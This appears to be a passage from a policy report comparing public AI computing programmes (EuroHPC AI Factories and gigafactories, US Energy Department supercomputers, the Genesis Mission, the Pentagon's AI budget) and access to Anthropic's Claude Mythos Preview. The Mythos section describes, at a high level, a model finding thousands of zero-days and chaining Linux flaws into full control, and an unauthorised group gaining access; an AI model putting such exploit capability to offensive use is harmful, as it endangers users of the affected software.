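The EU's counterpart is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership between the Union and participating states that buys supercomputers and shares them out. The host state pays part of the cost of each machine. Under the partnership's founding regulation, the Union's share of a machine's time is proportional to its share of the cost, up to about half for the largest machines. The host state, or a group of states that paid together, allocates the rest under its own rules.

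Most of the machines were designed for science. In 2024 EuroHPC JU began adding *AI Factories*, centres that combine access to a supercomputer with technical advice, data and training. According to slides by EuroHPC JU, there are now 19 in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller "antennas" that help users elsewhere reach them, for a total investment of €2.6 billion. Many factories opened before their machines were running, and in January 2026 Axner (2026) listed ten whose new systems had not arrived, in cities including Stuttgart, Vienna and Amsterdam. Until those systems arrive, the factories' users have to share the machines already running.

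Small firms and start-ups working on AI can use the Union's share for free. Larger companies can pay by the hour, as LUMI's *Access calls for AI factories* explains for the machine in Finland. The award sizes below come from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech national supercomputing centre, with Sarvam's award added for comparison:

| Route | Processor-hours | Duration | Time to a decision |
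|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| Sarvam AI (India) | 17.9 million | 6 months | About 3 months |

Playground and Fast Lane are first-come, first-served. For Playground, staff check only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, according to EuroHPC JU. Large Scale applicants compete, with two cut-off dates a month, and specialists evaluate their proposals. Start-ups that have won certain European Innovation Council prizes skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

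These waits are short: a team applying to NAIRR for a full research allocation can wait three months. They are short partly because the awards are small, and a mistaken award of 5,000 hours wastes little computing time.

A cap limits how much all these firms can have between them. EuroHPC JU reserves up to 30% of its own share of machine time for industrial innovation. Take JUPITER, the partnership's most powerful machine, which is in Germany and has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. At 90% use it supplies around 189 million processor-hours a year. If the Union has half of those and small firms can use 30% of that half, they get

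189 million × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 28 million processor-hours.

That would cover 568 of the largest Fast Lane awards, or 11 of the largest Large Scale ones. One award the size of Sarvam's would take almost two-thirds of it. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER was still fifth in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in November 2026, and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

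The EU has also tried a small version of India's approach. *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals* describes the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, in which four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million processor-hours. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, received about 2 million hours, a ninth of what Sarvam got. Tilde used them to train an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages, which it released in September 2025.

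### The gigafactories in late 2026

The largest EuroHPC award would keep about 300 processors busy for a year, which isn't enough to compete with a frontier developer. To close this gap, the EU plans to build *AI gigafactories*, sites with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each, three times the size of JUPITER. The plan described in the first section had five sites and a €20 billion fund. The EU now wants up to seven sites, and e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that it has halved the planned public support to €10 billion.

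EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out the terms. There are two sizes of site, and each would open in two phases:

| | Medium site (up to 4) | Large site (up to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Processors in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

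Processor numbers are minimums, measured in H100-equivalents. Member states must contribute at least as much money as the EU. If all seven sites go ahead, the first phase will cost the EU €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

The EU will buy computing time from the gigafactories rather than own them. Consortia of companies must raise the money, build the sites and run them. In return, the EU and member states promise to buy a share of the computing time at an agreed price, in instalments over about five years, and will pass it on to public-interest users. A consortium must also try to give them one undivided block of processors when they need it for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model. The EU could therefore use a gigafactory to make an award as large as Sarvam's.

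The EU can pay at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. For a €4.5 billion site with €3 billion of equipment, that would be €510 million. If national governments matched that amount, public funding would total €1.02 billion, or 23% of the site's cost, and would not cover electricity.

Bidders told a news site they doubted whether this was enough, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Their main worry was that very few European companies want to rent processors to train their own models. They also objected to having to plan a second phase with money that nobody has yet approved. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics but still considering a bid. Others were more willing. Telefónica, Banco Santander and the Spanish government are in one consortium,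 and the telecoms company Telia has formed another with Nokia and three smaller firms.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission first hoped to choose the sites around the end of 2025, but did not open bidding until 30 July 2026. It set a deadline of 12 November, then in October moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. In November the Commission gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. On 25 November it moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

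Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called an earlier delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for the extra time to arrange finance and contracts. She told reporters that the Commission had expected four or five proposals but received 77 expressions of interest, covering 60 locations (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). Expressing interest required very little of those companies, so the bids will be a better measure of their interest.

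The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. Sites would have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating, so the first could open in the second half of 2028. Most of the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so a programme meant to make Europe more independent relies on US companies, and on the US government's permission, for its central component.

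### One large award or many small ones

India gave Sarvam about as many computing hours as 360 of the largest Fast Lane awards would provide, and Sarvam produced two large open models within a year. The European awards are more likely to help a company adapt a model for hospital records or factory inspections, and few of those projects would make the news even if they went well. Neither India nor the EU has published figures that would allow a direct comparison of how many users they served or what those users achieved.

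The two approaches also carry different risks. India would have lost most of the first year's subsidy if Sarvam's training run had failed. The EU risks at most 50,000 hours on each Fast Lane project, but it can make hundreds of these awards without producing a model that competes with those from the United States or China. Tilde's model suggests that an award between these two sizes can work, since a couple of million hours was enough for work on neglected languages.

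India set a stronger condition for its support than EuroHPC, requiring Sarvam to make its models public. EuroHPC gives small firms free access for innovation and generally lets them keep what they build. Letting firms keep their work makes sense when a start-up is adapting a model to its own customers' data, but it is harder to justify for the largest awards, where the public pays for most of the work.

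### Money for testing

Both programmes spend far more on building AI than on checking it. The Indian cabinet originally allocated about ₹4,563 crore of the mission's budget to computing and ₹20.46 crore to Safe & Trusted AI, a ratio of 223 to one. Sarvam's subsidy alone was almost five times the safety budget.

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 under the Safe & Trusted AI heading. It works through universities and other partners rather than a large central laboratory. The projects chosen by late 2025 included tools to detect deepfakes, a study of gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and software that searches AI systems for security weaknesses. These projects are useful because deepfakes and biased advice already do harm in India, but they do not give the institute the capacity to test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons.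 The institute also has no legal power to demand access to such a model.

The European Commission's AI Office has such a power, so it avoids the main weakness of Britain's AISI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can order a developer to hand over documents, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

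The office's capacity is small relative to its powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators, and their work went well beyond testing. AISI has more than 100 technical staff for testing and research alone. To fill the gap, the Commission offered outside specialists contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 to help it assess dangerous capabilities. AISI's annual budget is several times that amount. The contracts covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, along with software for testing AI agents.

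The first phase of the gigafactories will cost the EU about 110 times as much as those contracts. Some gap is expected, because a processor costs far more than a test. But the office may have to examine several frontier models a year, from companies with thousands of engineers.

### Is safety testing a condition of support?

Neither programme appears to require a company to test its model for dangerous capabilities in return for computing time. The checks for EuroHPC's Playground route cover only eligibility and technical feasibility. India required openness from Sarvam, but the published terms of the award did not require an outside safety test before release.

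The EU's gigafactory tender requires each project to comply with the AI Act and EU data protection law, and each site to screen its users, including those who come through a large cloud company. The screening covers foreign access and threats to the Union's security, not the behaviour of the models that users train. When bidding opened, the Commission said that technology developed at the sites would meet EU standards on safety and ethics (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). However, the AI Act already applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it used subsidised processors.

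The Act's testing duties also depend on size. It presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only developers of such models must evaluate them for severe dangers. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The largest EuroHPC award therefore provides at most

2.4 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

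about a third of the threshold. A company that trains a model from scratch on one such award will not normally have to test it for severe dangers. Sarvam's award could have supplied about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the line if the company had spent it all on one model and offered that model in Europe. India has no equivalent law.

There are decent arguments for exempting small awards from safety review. Models of this size are well behind the frontier, so they are unlikely to give an attacker much that isn't already available. A review would also take longer than the four days a Fast Lane applicant now waits for an answer. And most of these firms are not in the kind of race described by the economic model in the section on OpenAI's pledge, where a subsidy can push competitors to neglect safety.

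Those arguments are weaker for very large awards. A government has the most influence over a developer just before it hands over the processors, and testing would cost little compared with the award. One per cent of Sarvam's award would have provided 179,000 processor-hours for tests. But India would have struggled to find testers, because 1% of the project's cost is about an eighth of India's whole budget for safe AI.

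In its first phase, a large gigafactory with 40,000 processors could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight days. Its customers could then train models that fall under the EU AI Act's strictest rules, and the AI Office would have to be ready to check them.

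## Computing owned by the US Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Energy Department owns the US government's largest computers for open science, including Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It is also building AI machines with Nvidia and AMD, and will share the machines' computing power with its industrial partners. The Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI data centres of its own, but by December 2026 it had little prospect of getting the money.

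### Dividing time on Frontier and Aurora

Three programmes allocate time on both machines. INCITE, which supports very large research projects, gets up to 60%. The Leadership Computing Challenge, run by the department's office for computing research, gets about 30%, and the directors of the two computing centres allocate the last 10% at their discretion. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) explains how INCITE chooses projects.

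Researchers from any country can apply, but they must show that they can't do the work anywhere else. They submit a proposal of up to 15 pages. Panels of scientists rank the proposals on merit, and staff at the computing centres check whether each team's code is ready for the machine. A committee of the centres' directors and senior managers then makes the awards, subject to the department's approval. For 2027, proposals were due on 15 June 2026, with decisions due in November and computing starting on 1 February.

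INCITE counts time in *node-hours*. A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and each of Frontier's 9,856 nodes has four AI processors. The figures for 2026 include Polaris, a smaller machine that INCITE no longer offers:

| | Frontier | Aurora | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-hours requested | 82 million | 53 million | 6.9 million |
| Node-hours awarded | 37 million | 29.3 million | 2.45 million |
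| Requested for each one awarded | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Median award | 700,000 | 780,000 | 150,000 |

The median award on Frontier is 2.8 million processor-hours, twice the largest award open to researchers on Britain's Isambard-AI, although Frontier's chips are older.

INCITE's reviewers judged 88% of the 142 proposals, or about 125, worthy of support, but only 75 received computing time, so about 50 proposals they had endorsed got none. Of the 20 renewal proposals, 19 succeeded, compared with 46% of new proposals. A rejected team can appeal over a procedural or clerical error, but not over the scientific merit of its proposal.

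The Leadership Computing Challenge takes back a percentage of teams' unused computing hours in November and March and gives them to other projects, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). This discourages teams from asking for more than they need, but it can penalise a project that starts late because a key researcher has not arrived.

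Directors accept requests all year, typically for less than 75,000 node-hours, according to INCITE. If the 37 million node-hours on Frontier are 60% of the available time, the directors' 10% is about 6.2 million node-hours, enough for 82 awards of 75,000. Some of that time goes to the laboratories' own strategic programmes.

NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, California, explains that each Office of Science programme, such as physics or biology, has a fixed share of the centre's computing hours and judges the proposals in its field.

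### Little room for safety tests

INCITE encourages AI projects and sometimes sends them to a specialist data and AI panel. But Berrill and colleagues break down the 2026 awards by machine and by the applicant's career stage, not by field, and no figure for AI's share appears to have been published. No INCITE award seems to have been publicly identified as specifically for AI safety or reliability.

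The rules suit some kinds of safety research better than others. A team that wanted to train a series of large models from scratch, to see how dangerous behaviour develops, could make a good case that it needed Frontier. Testing a finished model usually means running thousands of separate, fairly small jobs, and INCITE will probably reject such work if a smaller machine could finish it in a reasonable time. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* also steers requests for less than 20% of the average award towards the other programmes. On Frontier that threshold is about 165,000 node-hours.

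Users also may not put classified information, or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, on these machines, which excludes some of the most important tests. An evaluator could use Frontier to study whether a model deceives its users, but would have trouble using it to test whether a model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen.

Directors' discretionary time is the most practical way to run an urgent test within these limits. An award of 75,000 node-hours on Frontier provides 300,000 processor-hours, which is plenty for many evaluations. As on Isambard-AI, the evaluator would still need a copy of the model.

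### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Its stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads the programme. The department is building a single platform where researchers could use its supercomputers together with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

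Genesis has raised money from many places, but much of the total consists of promises or donated services:

| Source | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, mainly for the platform | $320 million | Announced December 2025 |
| Competition for research teams | $293 million | 297 projects selected |
| Federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other services |
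| New Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion requested for 2027 | Both chambers rejected it |
| Senate's draft for Genesis work in three offices | $467.8 million for 2027 | Not yet law |

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* gives the company total and the congressional figures. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was "limited by funding". The stopgap law currently keeps the department's funding at last year's level.

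Most of the early money was not new. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of it to the department's regular yearly appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science already funded. Some came from the 2025 reconciliation law, which bypassed the usual appropriations process.

Competition for the team awards was much stiffer than for INCITE. Genesis received more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Teams usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

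Larger teams must include a national laboratory and a company. Universities are "encouraged but optional", according to slides from Berkeley Lab. This gives companies a stronger position than in INCITE, which doesn't require teams to have an industrial partner. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than any other kind of organisation.

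In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other donors include Google and Anthropic. Nvidia and AMD, which also supply the processors for the department's new machines, account for more than 60% of the total. The computing credits have the same drawbacks as those in NAIRR.

Companies expect to benefit too. An executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks described the contributions as an investment that would bring revenue later (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A laboratory that builds its software around donated Nvidia systems or OpenAI models may well pay for them once the credits run out.

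### Machines shared with chip makers

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, with AMD and the computer maker HPE. Oracle is also a partner in Lux. Argonne is to get two more from Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors and Solstice 100,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Oak Ridge and Argonne planned to install Lux and Equinox, respectively, in 2026. Researchers are expected to start using Discovery in 2029, according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*.

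The government normally buys its supercomputers, but in the AMD deal a laboratory provides the site, companies pay for hardware and software, and both sides use the computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*. The split of costs may be less simple, because OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge, describes AMD as "co-investing" in Lux with the department. The public also pays to run the machines. The rejected $1.2 billion request would have covered operations and building upgrades for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, along with some quantum computing work.

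The department argues that these partnerships cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months, MeriTalk reported. Building faster is useful when chips go out of date quickly.

But there appears to be no published figure for the companies' share of the time. On a machine the size of Solstice, small differences in the share matter a lot. At 90% use, it would supply

100,000 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 788 million processor-hours a year.

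A tenth of that is about 79 million hours. Epoch AI's lower estimate for training GPT-4.5 was 86 million hours on an older, slower chip, so a company with 10% of Solstice could probably train a model of that size every year. If the company could save up its share, it could use the whole machine for more than a month. The public would need to know both the company's percentage and the rules of the queue to judge whether it had got a good deal.

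It's also unclear how the department chose its partners. There seems to be no public account of a competition like the one India held for its rented processors. An official told Reuters that the AMD machines were meant to be the first of many such partnerships (Cherney, 2025, *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*). Without published criteria, a rival chip maker would struggle to show that the department had treated it unfairly.

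The Energy Department and the Pentagon both use Slurm, a program that decides which jobs run on a supercomputer and when. Nvidia has acquired SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. In an April 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to this dependence, warning that Nvidia could fix faults faster for its own chips and let Slurm work less well with AMD's, though she did not claim that it had done so. The risk is greatest at Oak Ridge, where both Frontier and the new machines use AMD processors.

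### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has its own role in Genesis. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes this role as classified AI development, data management and work on advanced model capabilities. One of the new Nvidia-based systems will run classified applications and should be ready in 2027, according to Fierce Network.

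These laboratories are an obvious place to test whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Testers have to know which details are correct to recognise a dangerous answer, and many of those details are secret. The rules for Frontier and Aurora prohibit putting such information on those machines, so the test needs a classified machine and staff with security clearances.

Little about such testing is public, and the laboratories have not disclosed how many processor-hours they spend on it. It is reasonable to keep the questions and answers secret because they could help someone build a weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify for the number of models tested or staff involved. AISI has published the number of models it has tested without revealing how to attack them.

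### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

The Pentagon asked for about $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. MeriTalk reported that $350 billion of this would come from a separate reconciliation bill, and $46 billion of that would go to government-owned AI infrastructure. The $46 billion is more than five times the NSF's annual budget and about 100 times what the Senate's draft would give Genesis.

The largest part appears to be the AI Arsenal initiative, a $29.5 billion plan described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon would build data centres for AI supercomputers at several sites, secure enough for highly classified intelligence. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a request for another $4.2 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, a programme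 that had never received money before. If the two don't overlap, they account for $33.7 billion of the total.

The military has a serious case for this spending. It wants AI to analyse threats, plan operations and manage supplies, but much of the information involved is classified, so it can't use Frontier or Aurora for that work. The Pentagon now pays for scattered clusters of processors, and officials argue that buying centrally would make better use of the government's purchasing power. An official also told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government. Owning machines would protect the military from rising rents and from a cloud provider ending its contract.

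Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, defended the whole budget as a "generational investment" in industry, readiness and new technology, according to Janes. These arguments support building secure computers, but they are weaker reasons for giving the Pentagon $46 billion at once and through a reconciliation bill.

### A bill that needs only 51 votes

*Reconciliation* is a procedure for passing certain spending and tax laws in the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The majority therefore doesn't have to bargain with the minority, which could otherwise demand money for its own priorities in return for its votes.

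The administration chose reconciliation partly to avoid that bargain. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that reconciliation stops Democrats from holding defence increases "hostage" in exchange for more civilian spending. The same budget would cut non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%.

Federal News Network's *DoD’s $961 billion budget hinges on one-time reconciliation bill* (2025) reports a senior defence official's explanation of why reconciliation appealed to the Pentagon for its 2026 budget. The Pentagon could spend the money over ten years, with fewer restrictions on what it bought. A company building a data centre may find a ten-year commitment more convincing than a budget that Congress revisits every year.

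But giving an agency ten years of flexible funding weakens Congress's annual review, because the agency already has the money for later years. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, called the 2025 bill a "blank check".

The details were also hard to check. For its 2026 request, the Pentagon estimated its reconciliation funding from a House committee's draft before Congress had passed the law. The administration also failed to submit two standard references that break down defence spending by account and programme, according to the office that analyses budgets for Congress (CBO, 2026).

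Some of the strongest objections in 2026 came from the president's own party. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican chairman of the defence appropriations subcommittee, wanted most or all of the money to come through the regular budget. He said his subcommittee had spent months fixing shortfalls caused by earlier reliance on one-time money, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted the Pentagon to explain how it was spending the $150 billion from 2025 before it asked for more.

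The House Appropriations Committee called the funding plan "risky and uncoordinated" in its report on the 2027 defence bill. It argued that the Pentagon should pay for recurring purchases through yearly appropriations, because a separate bill passes through different committees on a different timetable. If that bill fails, the Pentagon could have funding for only half of a programme.

Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested reconciliation money into their regular annual defence bill to fund priorities such as Golden Dome, drones and munitions. MeriTalk does not list AI data centres among these priorities, so it is unclear whether the bill includes any of the $46 billion.

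By June, McConnell thought it was safe to conclude that there would be no further reconciliation bill. In November, Coons said there was "no path forward", according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says*. In early December, President Trump insisted that Congress could not cut his $1.5 trillion defence total. Congress had still not agreed on overall spending, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the reconciliation plan as apparently at a dead end. Passing a reconciliation bill will be even harder in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

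The Pentagon could still build some AI data centres with regular appropriations. The data centres would then have to compete for money each year with ships, aircraft and salaries, which is how appropriators think most military purchases should work.

### Is military money displacing civilian science?

Military AI spending could take money, chips or staff away from civilian research and safety testing. The $46 billion the administration wanted can't have done so yet, because Congress has not provided it. Comparing that sum with the NSF's budget therefore doesn't measure what civilian science has lost.

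The best evidence of a connection is the White House's own budget, which proposed more for defence and less for nearly everything else. The White House also chose a procedure that would stop Democrats from trading one for the other. If Congress had passed both parts, it would have been fair to say the administration had paid for some of the military increase by cutting civilian programmes. So far Congress has resisted. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for the NSF, although the House wanted a cut.

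There is better evidence of money moving within the Energy Department, from other civilian work to AI. The $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office would have come from funds Congress had provided for hydrogen energy projects, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The same request would have cut the Office of Science by 13% and its biological and environmental research by 54%. Congress rejected the new office's budget, which blocked the transfer of hydrogen funds, at least for now.

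Genesis may also be reducing other research grants. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* argues that the money for Genesis team awards comes from the existing Office of Science budget, displacing other projects. Granted AI is a commercial site for grant applicants, so its account needs independent confirmation. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

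The $293 million will probably displace some other research if the budget stays the same. If all of it had come out of one year's Office of Science budget, it would have taken 3.6% of about $8.2 billion. Researchers did not necessarily lose that share of their funding, because many of the winning teams include physicists and chemists who would otherwise have applied for ordinary grants. They can continue their research but have to include AI in it. Scientists whose questions don't need AI are more likely to lose funding.

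Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, made a similar point at a House hearing in December 2025. She welcomed Genesis but said the administration's cuts to the department, including cancelled grants and dismissed scientists, would damage it, AIP reported. In April 2026 Gil defended the proposed science cuts, arguing that AI makes research more efficient and that private investors were filling the gap, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026). Private money may help fusion companies, but few investors will pay for cloud research or for tests that could delay an AI product.

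The Pentagon also expected to commit more than $200 million to Genesis in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion the year after, FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported. This would increase the money available to a civilian-led programme, but it could also change what the programme does. Genesis has a list of 33 national challenges, and those added when the Pentagon and other agencies joined include designing weapons components faster. If the Pentagon becomes one of the largest funders, the laboratories will have a reason to put its questions first.

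The Pentagon's spending would probably have a modest effect on the chip market. If it spent half of the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal on processors, at the roughly $39,000 each that the NSF paid in San Diego, it would get about 380,000, or 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Such an order might delay deliveries to a university by a few months, but the large cloud companies would have a much bigger effect on prices.

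Competition for staff could be a more serious problem. Classified data centres and some tests for biological and nuclear dangers both need engineers with security clearances. CAISI, with about $15 million a year, could not easily outbid a programme with billions. But there appears to be no public count of people who have left civilian laboratories or testing agencies for military AI work, so this is a plausible risk without documented cases.

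## Who could use Claude Mythos in 2026

In the spring of 2026, US agencies competed with companies and each other for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic chose who could use it instead of releasing it to the public. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add more users. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two successor models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide.

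### Why Anthropic held the model back

Most large programs contain mistakes that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a computer. Defenders and attackers search for these *vulnerabilities* in much the same way, so a model that finds them quickly helps whichever side gets it first. The most dangerous are *zero-days*, flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's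 servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

These claims come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and an unnamed administration official accused the company of "fear tactics". But Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, said people should take Mythos seriously.

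Anthropic wanted defenders to get Mythos early so they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and estimated in June that they were 6 to 12 months behind.

### Who got in first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own code and the open-source code they depended on.

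Anthropic decided at its own discretion who could use Mythos. It named a general criterion, critical software, but does not appear to have published a scoring system or explained why it left out particular organisations. No law required it to, since a company can normally choose its customers. Favouring the maintainers of common software made sense, because one repair to Linux protects everyone who installs the update, including people with no access to Mythos.

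Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if it divided them equally. Once participants had used the credits, they would pay $25 for every million *tokens* (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 for every million it generated. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### The objection to 70 more organisations

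Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to around 120. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity.

The press accounts give two reasons, the first of which was security. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and that Anthropic was investigating. Every additional organisation has employees and passwords that an intruder could exploit. That is a good reason to demand strong security from new members, although it also applies to the first 50.

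The second reason was compute, though the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. Officials reportedly feared that more users would leave too little capacity for the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the Journal's report that Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the new capacity would take time to arrive. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* suggests that officials wanted to protect access for the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, but this is the outlet's inference and no official appears to have confirmed it.

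Anthropic disputed the second reason. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing additional users with the government. Neither side published figures for Mythos's capacity or the government's use of it. The two sides may also have meant different things, because a company can have enough compute to admit 120 users but not enough to let them all use the model as much as they want.

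The White House relied on persuasion. No legal order against the expansion is publicly known, so Anthropic was apparently free to go ahead. But it had strong reasons to listen, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court and the White House was considering an executive action that could help settle the dispute.

About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion more than twice as large as the one officials had opposed. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before receiving access.

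Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, before the expansion, so the objection may have delayed the new members or changed the list. The company has not said whether it did. It is also unclear how many of the 70 were among the 150.

### An invented example of shared capacity

The compute objection is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 software scans a day. It has 50 users: a government agency that wants 160 scans a day and 49 companies that want 16 each. Their total demand is

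160 + (49 × 16) = 944 scans a day.

Everyone gets what they want. The developer then admits 70 more companies with the same needs, which raises demand to 2,064 scans, about twice what the chips can handle.

If it puts every request in a single queue, 1,064 scans go unfinished on the first day and the backlog grows by the same amount each day. After ten days, a new request has to wait more than ten days. Usage limits avoid the backlog, but someone has to decide how to set them:

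| Rule | Agency's scans a day | Each company's scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 160 | 16 |
| Equal limits for all 120 users | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Same percentage cut for everyone | 77.5 | 7.8 |
| 160 scans reserved for the agency | 160 | 7.1 |

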